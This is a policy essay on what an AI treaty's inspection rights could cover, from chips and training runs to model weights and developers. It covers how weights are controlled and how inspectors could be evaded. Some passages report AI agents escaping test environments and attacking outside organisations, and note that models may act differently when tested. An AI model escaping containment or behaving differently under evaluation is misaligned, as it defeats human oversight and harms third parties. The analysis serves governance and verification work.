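The computation required is tiny compared with training. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the first example makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The cluster that trained the model does that much computation in about a second.

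It is less clear how far computing at run time can replace training. Ansari suggests that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training plus heavy computing at run time might match 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, but this is an illustration, not a measurement. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines the trade-off in a simplified mathematical model, where software scores several attempts at a task and picks the best. Extra attempts helped more than extra training data when the task was easy enough and the scoring was good, but this advantage shrank as the task got harder. If real systems behave the same way, computing at run time will weaken limits on training most in fields where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

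Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine but are not enough on their own. That seems right for a treaty too. A threshold can be rough, as long as it is low enough, if the mandate lets inspectors test any model that crosses it. But if staying below the threshold counts as proof of compliance, any gap in the counting rules becomes a way to evade the treaty.

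Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that governments would stop training before anyone had built a catastrophically dangerous model. They accept that if such a model already existed, a treaty would also have to control its use, with more intrusive checks. An inspector whose mandate covered only training runs could find out how the developer had made the model, but would have no right to ask who was running it.

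## Could the object be the model weights?

Chips, clusters and training runs are used to produce a model, whereas the weights are the model itself. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use all of the model's abilities without asking the developer. A treaty that covered only chips, clusters and training runs would give inspectors no right to ask where the weights had gone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, gives the fullest official argument for controlling weights. The Bureau reasoned that a rival can often find a model's design in published papers or reverse-engineer the code around it. But the design is useless without trained weights, and producing those takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having a copy of the weights also makes it easier to remove safeguards,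 such as those that stop a chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon. If a terrorist group obtained the weights, it might keep the model's abilities permanently.

Model weights are the closest of the candidates to what a treaty would aim to control, because nobody can run a dangerous model without them, but they are also the hardest to account for.

### Why the books still balance after a theft

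The size of a weights file is easy to work out:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 1 trillion weights fills 2 terabytes. A trillion is a realistic example, since Scher and colleagues put today's models at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits halves the file, and rounding them to 4 bits halves it again, usually with some loss of quality. The 2-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 27 minutes.

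Material accountancy fails completely when a thief takes a copy:

| | Uranium store | Model store |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 kg | 1 file |
| Declared receipts and shipments | None | None |
| Secret removal | 100 kg | 1 perfect copy |
| Closing stock | 900 kg | 1 file |
| Discrepancy | 100 kg | None |

Counting every copy would not solve the problem. A 2-terabyte model fills the memory of 25 H100s, so a company running it on 100,000 H100s would have up to 4,000 legitimate copies. Software creates and deletes these copies as demand changes and servers restart. Any declared total would soon be out of date, and it would not include a stolen copy on an undeclared drive.

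Inspectors also can't judge how dangerous a model is from the size of its file. Before training, the same model consists of a trillion random numbers and fills the same 2 terabytes. Inspectors usually have to run a model to find out what it can do.

Running a stolen copy would not require a large cluster either. Under the MIRI draft treaty, an owner may keep sixteen H100s unregistered. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 8-bit version of a trillion-parameter model and leave 280 gigabytes for its working data. The draft's limits on training would not apply to someone who only ran the model.

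### The American attempt to control weights as an item

The Bureau's January 2025 rule added entry 4E091 to the American list of controlled goods, which required a licence to export the parameters of any unpublished model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. "Parameters" meant every value learned in training. The operation count included later fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the training data.

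The licence requirement applied worldwide and also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Officials would refuse licences by default for most destinations. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, could generally receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

The exclusions are more instructive for a treaty than the main rule:

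- The entry did not cover published weights.
- It did not cover a model built on published weights if the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- It did not cover an unpublished model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one.

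Suppose matching the best published model would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company could then export an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, twice the nominal limit, without a licence. The allowance for extra training would rise to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If published models were about a year behind the best unpublished ones, the control would stop covering a new model roughly a year after its developer finished it.

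The Bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a model weaker than a free one. That makes sense for a rule meant to deny rivals an advantage. The same rule would work badly in a treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands, because it would stop applying to an ability as soon as that ability became widely available.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Bureau announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau formally removed entry 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, although many accounts treat the May announcement as the end of the entry. Its definition of controlled weights therefore stayed in American regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months.

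#### Two models controlled by name

The Commerce Department tried a different approach on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any destination or any foreign person. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), identifies the models by name rather than by a compute threshold. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

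The department used an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. It later withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

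The episode exposed an ambiguity that treaty drafters would also face, over whether controls on model weights extend to remote use of the model. Customers send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. The 2025 rule covered the weights but placed no new restrictions on this kind of access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds that recent regulations suggest that letting a foreigner use a hosted model does not count as "releasing" it.

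A treaty that covered "model weights" would therefore give inspectors a claim to the file and its storage, but probably not to the customer records. A treaty that covered "the model" might include both, but it would lead to the same argument. Listing individual models would avoid disputes about thresholds, but drafters would have to decide when a retrained version becomes a new model that the list does not cover.

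### What inspectors could examine

Inspectors with a mandate based on weights could test what a model can do. They might ask it to break into a copy of a real company's network, or to plan the production of a dangerous virus. If it succeeds, they know it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with a better prompt, extra software tools or a little fine-tuning. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

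The operator could cheat more simply by connecting the inspectors to a weaker model. To prevent this, the inspectors could record a *hash* of the tested model's file, a fingerprint like those in Shavit's scheme for training runs. They could return unannounced three months later and compare it with the hashes of files on randomly chosen servers. Matching hashes would show that those servers held the tested model.

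Hashes cannot help inspectors find a hidden copy, since the inspectors would first need access to the drive that holds it. Hashes are also easy to evade, because changing one of the trillion weights by the smallest possible amount gives the file a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. Comparing the weights themselves is harder to evade, because light fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly unchanged. But inspectors would need both files, and a cheat could still disguise a copy by rearranging the parts of the network without altering its output.

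*Access logs* would record who opened the file, from which machine, and how much data left the building. Suppose a site answers 100 million questions a day and sends out 4 kilobytes per answer, or 400 gigabytes a day in total. A sudden transfer of 2 terabytes would stand out because it equals five days' normal traffic. A thief who hid the file in 1 per cent of the traffic would need 500 days, or 125 days for a 4-bit version. Limits on outgoing data therefore work well against a quick theft but less well against a slow one.

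Inspectors could also check how the developer protects the file: which machines hold it, who can read it, and whether it is encrypted. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. As of September 2024, no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top levels aim to keep out a foreign state.

These storage checks all assume that the developer wants to keep the file safe. A government that intended to break a treaty could order its own company to switch off the log and copy the file. IAEA inspectors also face governments that may cheat, but they can measure the uranium that remains. An inspector of weights would have to rely on whistleblowers, tamper-proof recording equipment, or evidence that someone was running the copy elsewhere.

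The need to keep weights secret makes inspection harder. Inspectors need some access to a file to confirm that it matches its declaration, but a foreign inspector who left with a copy would have taken the developer's most valuable property. Testing would therefore have to happen on the host's premises, on equipment that both sides had examined. Inspectors could take away the file's hash and the test results but no storage devices.

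### What government institutes test now

Government institutes already do some of this testing. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release.

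According to Belfield, evaluations by such institutes were to cover abilities with both civil and military uses, effects on society, the safety and security of the system, and loss of control. Belfield adds that this independent testing requires structured access to the model and perhaps the weights themselves. Structured access means the developer keeps the weights and lets testers use the model under agreed conditions, for instance with some safeguards switched off.

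Neither government gave its institute the power to demand models when it set the institute up. Testing depends on the developer's consent, so the developer can decide which version to provide, when to provide it, and how much access to allow. Published weights are the exception, because anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing the company's permission.

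In the United States, companies' consent to government tests became less free in 2026. In the June letter that eased the controls on Mythos, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had already called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A company may find it hard to refuse a test when the department requesting it can also stop the company's sales. But that leverage depends on American law and would not get an inspector into a Chinese laboratory.

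The EU has a firmer legal basis in Article 92 of its AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through the developer's ordinary software interface or other technical means, "including source code". The article does not name weights, so a developer could dispute whether the Commission may ask for them.

### How the EU's wording limits its reach

The AI Act places its duties on companies that put models on the European market. Whether a model had reached that market became important in summer 2026, because Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, excludes earlier research, testing and development, except testing in real-world conditions.

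OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

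It emerged in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

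Some lawyers doubt the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. Scannell said that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen had already called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

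Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an accidental escape from a closed test does not obviously meet that definition. The Commission could instead argue that the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), but that argument would still have to overcome the exemption.

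By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation into either company. A spokesperson said the Commission was assessing their replies, while Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, its reading would be of little use to inspectors. The Act would begin to apply only when a model escaped, so a fine would be possible, but it would be too late to inspect the security meant to prevent the escape. A treaty could avoid this dispute by attaching the inspection right to the weights themselves and specifying the stage of development at which that right begins.

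### When would safeguards start?

Training produces many versions of a model, and its owner can use several of them before the public sees any. A treaty could start safeguards at any of four points.

| Starting point | What inspectors could examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | Every saved version | Little, but most of the files would be of no interest |
| End of training | The finished file | Earlier versions, and models that the developer never calls finished |
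| First internal use | Models that staff run or test | Unused copies |
| Release | What customers receive | Theft, internal use and escapes during testing |

Starting the accounts at the *first checkpoint* would mean tracking a lot of data. A checkpoint from which training can resume must store the optimizer state as well as the weights, which takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. One checkpoint a day for 90 days would total 1,260 terabytes, much of which the developer might delete within days. Full accounts of these files would be expensive and reveal little, because the early versions of the model can do almost nothing.

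The end of training is hard to identify. After the main run, developers continue with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often while their staff are using the model. A company that wanted to delay inspection could describe a model in daily use as unfinished.

The EU Act's main duties begin roughly at *release*, and the escapes of summer 2026 show the weakness of that choice. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own research and never release it.

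*First internal use* is the most promising of the four if the treaty defines it by something an inspector can check. The treaty could, for example, define it as the moment an operator first connects the weights to tools, meaning software that lets a model run commands or reach a network. The operator's configuration files and logs would record that moment. Under such a rule, inspectors could have examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments before any agent escaped from them.

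Drafters could also borrow the graduated approach of paragraph 34 of INFCIRC/153, under which states report uranium in the early stages of processing but account for it fully only later. From the first checkpoint, a developer would report where it kept the weight files and who could read them. The rules would add testing, hashes and access logs once the model was first connected to tools. A state could still steal or copy a checkpoint before then, so inspectors would need to make some spot checks of the early reports.

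### Can safeguards end once weights are public?

Nuclear safeguards end when material is used up, too dilute or irrecoverable. Running a model does not use up its weights, and publishing them makes them easier to recover. Inspectors could watch a developer erase a model from every declared drive, but they could not know that no other copy existed. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can certify that a chip has been destroyed, but a similar certificate for a file would give little assurance.

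Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, checking the developer's storage is pointless, and inspectors can test the model without anyone's permission. Accounting for its weights could sensibly stop then. But if every other obligation stopped too, a developer could escape inspection by publishing its most dangerous model. The exclusion of published weights from 4E091 had the same flaw, although the Bureau kept the option of acting later if the risks grew.

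The Bureau accepted that flaw in January 2025 because it knew of no published model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and to develop defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have built some of the leading translation programs on them.

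Open weights have since spread. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes them as surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. In Khawam's view, developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right points in the chain.

The obvious time for a treaty to require inspection of model weights is just before they are published. Belfield calls this kind of rule a *release gate*. Independent testers examine the model, and a regulator can require more tests or stronger safeguards before authorising its release. Since nobody can recall a published model, the tests would need to cover what users could do with it after removing the safeguards by fine-tuning.

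The US government might find it difficult to promise to restrict the publication of weights. Vagle notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way. If courts decided that publishing weights was protected speech, the United States might be unable to enforce part of a treaty it had signed.

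### Passing on abilities without the file

Even perfect control of every copy of a model's weights would not stop distillation, in which another model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities by learning from its answers. The original weights can stay where they are stored throughout. Comparing hashes would not reveal the distillation either, because the new model's weights are different numbers, often in a different arrangement.

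The answers take up very little space. Suppose a company collects 1 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At about four bytes per token, that is 8 gigabytes of text, or 1/250 the size of the 2-terabyte model. If the company spreads its questions over 1,000 accounts, each account receives only 1,000 answers, which is not unusual for a business customer.

An inspector whose mandate covered only weights could examine a new model and a stronger one and still not know whether the new one had been trained on the stronger one's outputs. Similar mistakes or turns of phrase might raise suspicion, but they could also come from public text that many models are trained on, which already contains a lot of AI-written material. Better evidence would come from the customer records of the company that owned the stronger model, or from the training data of the company that built the new one. The treaty would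 have to grant access to those records and data separately.

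## Would one object do, or must a mandate combine several?

### One company under four mandates

Larkfield, an invented AI company, owns 20,000 H100s in a data centre in its home country and rents another 2,000 abroad. At home it trains a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which takes about 18 days if the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and reach 50 per cent of their peak speed. On the rented chips it spends about seven hours, or 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, fine-tuning a model that anyone can download. It keeps the new model's weights in three places: the home data centre, the rented site and a backup vault that contains no AI chips.

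Suppose both countries have signed a treaty whose inspection rights attach to a single object. The table compares four versions. The cluster version covers groups of more than 16 H100s. The threshold for declaring either a training run or the weights of an unpublished model is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| | Chips | Clusters | Training runs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a declaration | Holding AI chips: Larkfield declares 20,000 and its foreign landlord 2,000 | Two clusters, one in each country | The large run, before it starts | The new model, once staff connect it to tools |
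| What inspectors may enter | Storerooms and server halls | Both buildings, including power and cable rooms | The home data centre, during the run | All three storage sites |
| What they may read | Serial numbers and shipping records | Floor plans, cabling maps and power records | The run's code, data and job schedule | Access logs and security settings |
| What they may copy | The stock list | Power and network measurements | Fingerprints of the weights, and compute totals | The file's hash and their own test results |
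| What they may not see | Anything the chips compute | Code, data and customers' names | Other jobs, and the model after the run | Training code, customer records and other models |
| What they would miss | Both training jobs and the vault | The purpose of any job, and the vault | The fine-tuning, and any later copying of the weights | The fine-tuned model, stolen copies and the next run |

The chip inspector never learns that Larkfield rents chips abroad, because their owner registers them under its own name. Only the weights inspector has a reason to visit the vault.

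All four inspectors miss the fine-tuning, and combining their findings would not help much, because inspecting several objects does not make up for a threshold that is too high. The job is too small to fall under the treaty on runs, and the treaty on weights excludes published models. The foreign site's power records would show seven hours of heavy use, which breaks no rule.

Combining them does help if Larkfield cheats. Suppose it follows the declared run with a secret one of the same size. The chip inspector still finds 20,000 chips. The cluster inspector sees 36 days at full load, but a treaty on clusters alone does not forbid that. The run inspector left on day 18, when the declared run ended. An inspector with both the power records and the run declaration would see 18 days of unexplained work. IAEA inspectors get the same benefit from a second measuring point at a conversion plant.

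The mismatch would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof, since the chips might have been running models for customers. Larkfield's home site can perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, five times the declared run. Inspectors need an account of the other four-fifths of that capacity even if the company is honest.

### Schemes that combine objects

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* arranges the objects in sequence. Verifiers locate the chips, rule out sites that could not support a large training run, and then check what the remaining sites compute. If they miss some chips in the first step, they will not check the workloads of those chips later.

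The same work treats testing models as a separate goal with its own problem, which is how inspectors can be sure they are testing the right model. To confirm that the weights they tested are the weights in use, inspectors could use a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Current chips may not be secure enough to protect this method from a capable state.

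#### The MIRI draft as a whole

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses three of the four objects, each for a different purpose. Inspectors would use chip registers to decide where to go, the definition of a covered cluster to establish their right of access, and the limits on training runs to judge compliance.

Under the draft, Larkfield could not train its new model, because 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is 30 times the ban threshold. It could keep its chips and use them to run existing models under continuous monitoring. The fine-tuning job would need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the rented site. The draft covers this job, which all four single-object treaties missed, because it sets its reporting threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A treaty that covered only training runs could do the same with that threshold if it had some way to find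 undeclared runs.

Despite its headline ban, the draft lets the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The body may also test models from declared runs, and it uses the results to decide whether to change the thresholds. But no article requires owners to account for stored weights, so Larkfield's vault would remain outside the system.

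#### Declared runs on covered chips

Daley describes a lighter arrangement between the United States and China, to test an argument rather than to propose a design. Each country would declare any training run above an agreed size on covered chips before it began. Failing to declare one would be a breach, but a declared run could go ahead under monitoring. The arrangement would not limit what anyone may train, because its aim is to warn the other side.

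National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare a narrow set of those records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. If the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Larkfield would declare its large run and train the model, and inspectors might never visit.

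Daley's rule ties chips and training runs together more tightly than the MIRI draft does. A run counts only if it is done on covered chips, so any gap in the list of chips also leaves a gap in the rule on runs. The MIRI draft limits training runs on any hardware, so a run that broke those limits on unlisted chips would still be illegal, although inspectors would have little chance of finding it.

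Daley adds that such a bargain could work only if both governments expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. A government that believes a large enough lead would be decisive has no reason to give warning.

#### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues first consider what evidence a verifier would need, then where it could come from. Verifiers must check that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and that the models involved have the required properties. They must also rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. Six "layers" could each supply such evidence.

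| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A total to compare with the declared jobs | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
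| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from insiders | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues want several layers at once, so that one can catch what another misses. If three layers each missed a third of violations, and failed independently, all three would miss only about 4 per cent. Real failures would overlap. A government that frightened its engineers into silence, for example, would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Combining hardware layers with human ones therefore gives better protection than combining human layers alone.

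The scheme covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months. Larkfield's large run lasts only 18 days, but it uses as much chip time as 4,000 chips would in three months, so a sensible rule would count it.

These layers are methods, and each needs its own legal basis. A right to count chips does not include a right to interview the engineer who installed them, so the MIRI draft provides for interviews separately. It also cancels non-disclosure agreements that would stop someone reporting a violation, and obliges members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear system has no such protection for informants.

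### Could reporting come early and inspection later?

Negotiators could write a mandate that covers several AI objects but applies stricter requirements to some than to others. Paragraph 34 of the IAEA's model agreement does this for uranium, requiring only reports at the early stages of processing and full accounts at later ones. Under a similar AI mandate, inspectors would never visit most chip owners.

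The voluntary reports that Krawec describes fill part of the gap before full accounting begins. States can use them to report trade in uranium concentrate, and to send information monthly or quarterly where the Additional Protocol requires it only once a year. AI developers already publish *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding reports of incidents and misuse, detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and notices of outside audits.

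Other proposals phase in the duties over time. In Belfield's plan, developers at first only notify their government of a large training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval. For chips, the plan moves from serial numbers and a registry to random audits, and then to security features in the hardware. Companies would have a reason to accept each step because a government could stop those that refused from accumulating large numbers of chips.

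Scher and colleagues sketch a similar path between governments. In an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and location but leaving out weights and algorithms. They would also give notice of major training runs. Later, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Scher and colleagues call this one hypothetical route, not a recommendation.

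Grading over several years suits AI well enough, since governments could stop at whatever stage they trusted. Grading by stage of production, as paragraph 34 does, is harder because AI leaves less time to react. Turning natural uranium into a bomb takes months, so a report and an occasional visit are enough to give warning. Larkfield's 20,000 chips, once installed and connected, need about 14 hours to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Reports alone might be enough for boxed chips or very small groups of chips. For a large working cluster, the stronger measures have to be in place before anyone starts a forbidden job.

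Grading by size also gives cheats time. Scher and colleagues consider a timetable that would allow 10 days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. That would match the order in which intelligence services could find them. But owners of smaller sites would know inspectors were coming and could use the delay to hide chips.

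### What does each object give away?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley, who recounts the episode, stresses that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

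Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for such failures, which Daley applies to AI. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

By this standard the four objects rank as follows, from the best bargain to the worst:

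1. *Chips.* A register reveals how much computing capacity a country has and where it is. Much of this is already public for the largest sites. In return, the other side learns roughly the most that the declared chips could train.
2. *Clusters.* Floor plans, cabling and power records reveal more about how a company works. They also show whether the capacity is in use.
3. *Training runs.* Code and data reveal a developer's methods, which a rival could copy. They are also the most direct evidence about a limit on training. Fingerprints and partial repeats of a run would lower the cost, once they work reliably.
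4. *Weights.* A leaked copy gives away the finished product. Yet inspectors who have examined the file still cannot rule out another copy elsewhere.

The ranking assumes that governments mainly fear theft. It changes if they fear attack, because a chip register would show an attacker what to target. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in fewer places partly because the chips would then be easier to disable, and their draft permits members to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort. A country worried about air strikes might rather show inspectors its models than the locations of its chips. The fear would be weaker for the largest data centres, which satellites can see anyway.

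Combining objects also exposes things that no single object would. Suppose Larkfield declares its number of chips to one inspector, the length of its run to another and the total FLOP to a third. Anyone with all three figures can work out how efficiently its engineers use their hardware:

3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP ÷ (20,000 chips × about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second × 1.5 million seconds) = 50 per cent

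None of the three figures is very sensitive by itself, but a competitor would like to know the result of combining them. Daley expects AI to make such inferences easier, so a record that seemed harmless when governments signed a treaty might not stay harmless. If governments respond by sharing less, domestic opponents of the treaty can use the added doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

It therefore matters who receives the records. Daley's joint secretariat would get only a narrow set. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body passes everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That rule makes sense between the two countries, since they could hardly rely on each other's summaries. But if Larkfield were French or Indian, its government would be handing the company's records to the two strongest AI powers.

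### The developer as a fifth object

Inspectors could also be assigned to a company. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. An inspector assigned to Larkfield could follow its staff from the home data centre to the rented chips and the vault. The inspector could examine the fine-tuning job however little computing it took, and could also examine a new training method that made every FLOP threshold out of date.

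Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies this idea to national law. Developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review of those reports and of the developer's tests. They would also have to protect their whole development environment, including the weights, from outsiders and from their own staff. These duties would apply between model releases, when a rule triggered by a particular model might give inspectors nothing to examine.

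Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a September essay, proposing that AI companies admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that work with evaluators has begun and lists them among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, measures to pace the frontier as a whole, and speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

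Discussing the September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection is strong against voluntary access, which a company can presumably withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. It is weaker against a law that binds every developer, although a market leader might still help write rules that suit it.

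*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Both accounts can be right, since a company may want limits other than Amodei's.

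#### From national law to a treaty

Governments already station inspectors in private businesses. Scher and colleagues mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the company's own government. An evaluator who had an employee's access and reported to a foreign government would see the developer's code, data, weights and plans, so inspecting the developer would protect secrets less well than inspecting any of the other four objects.

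The MIRI draft nevertheless includes limited inspection of organisations and researchers. The United States and China could place auditors in selected "high-risk" organisations, such as former AI research companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Inspectors could also interview researchers and monitor where they work. The draft includes these measures because it restricts research into better algorithms, which may need few chips and so leave little for a cluster inspector to find.

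Developers are also hard to define, and headcount is a poor guide. Scher and colleagues count 1,135 contributors to Google's Gemini 1.5 but only 199 authors on the paper describing DeepSeek-V3. They also cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A threshold of 200 staff would miss a team of that size. Defining developers by the computing power they use would work better, but inspectors would again have to count chips or measure runs.

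A company can also split itself up. Larkfield could move its fine-tuning team into a new firm with 20 employees, or its government could hire the team for a military laboratory. An evaluator at Larkfield would notice that the team had left but would have no right to follow them.

### Who may redraw the definitions?

All of these definitions will become outdated, and a mandate that covers several objects has several definitions to update. Nuclear law and the MIRI draft differ greatly in who can change the definitions.

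| Change | Who makes it | Who can stop it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a nuclear material | The IAEA's Board | Each state, for its own existing agreement | Indefinitely |
| Reading existing nuclear rules in a new way | The IAEA's secretariat | A state that wins a formal dispute | Until such a challenge succeeds |
| Urgent change to an AI threshold | The head of the draft's technical body | The United States or China, by withholding approval | 30 days, unless both approve |
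| Other technical AI definitions | The technical body | The United States or China, by veto | Indefinitely |
| Amending the draft treaty | The United States and China together | Either of them | Indefinitely |

The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, could move the starting point of safeguards in Policy Papers 18 and 21 because the phrase "suitable for fuel fabrication" is open to interpretation. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP leaves almost no room for interpretation. Such precise numbers prevent many disputes, but they also keep inspectors from adapting the rules by reinterpreting them, as nuclear inspectors have done, so an AI treaty needs an explicit power to change the numbers.

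The draft's urgent procedure covers FLOP thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of an AI chip. If a manufacturer designed a powerful processor that fell outside that definition, the technical body would have to use its ordinary procedure.

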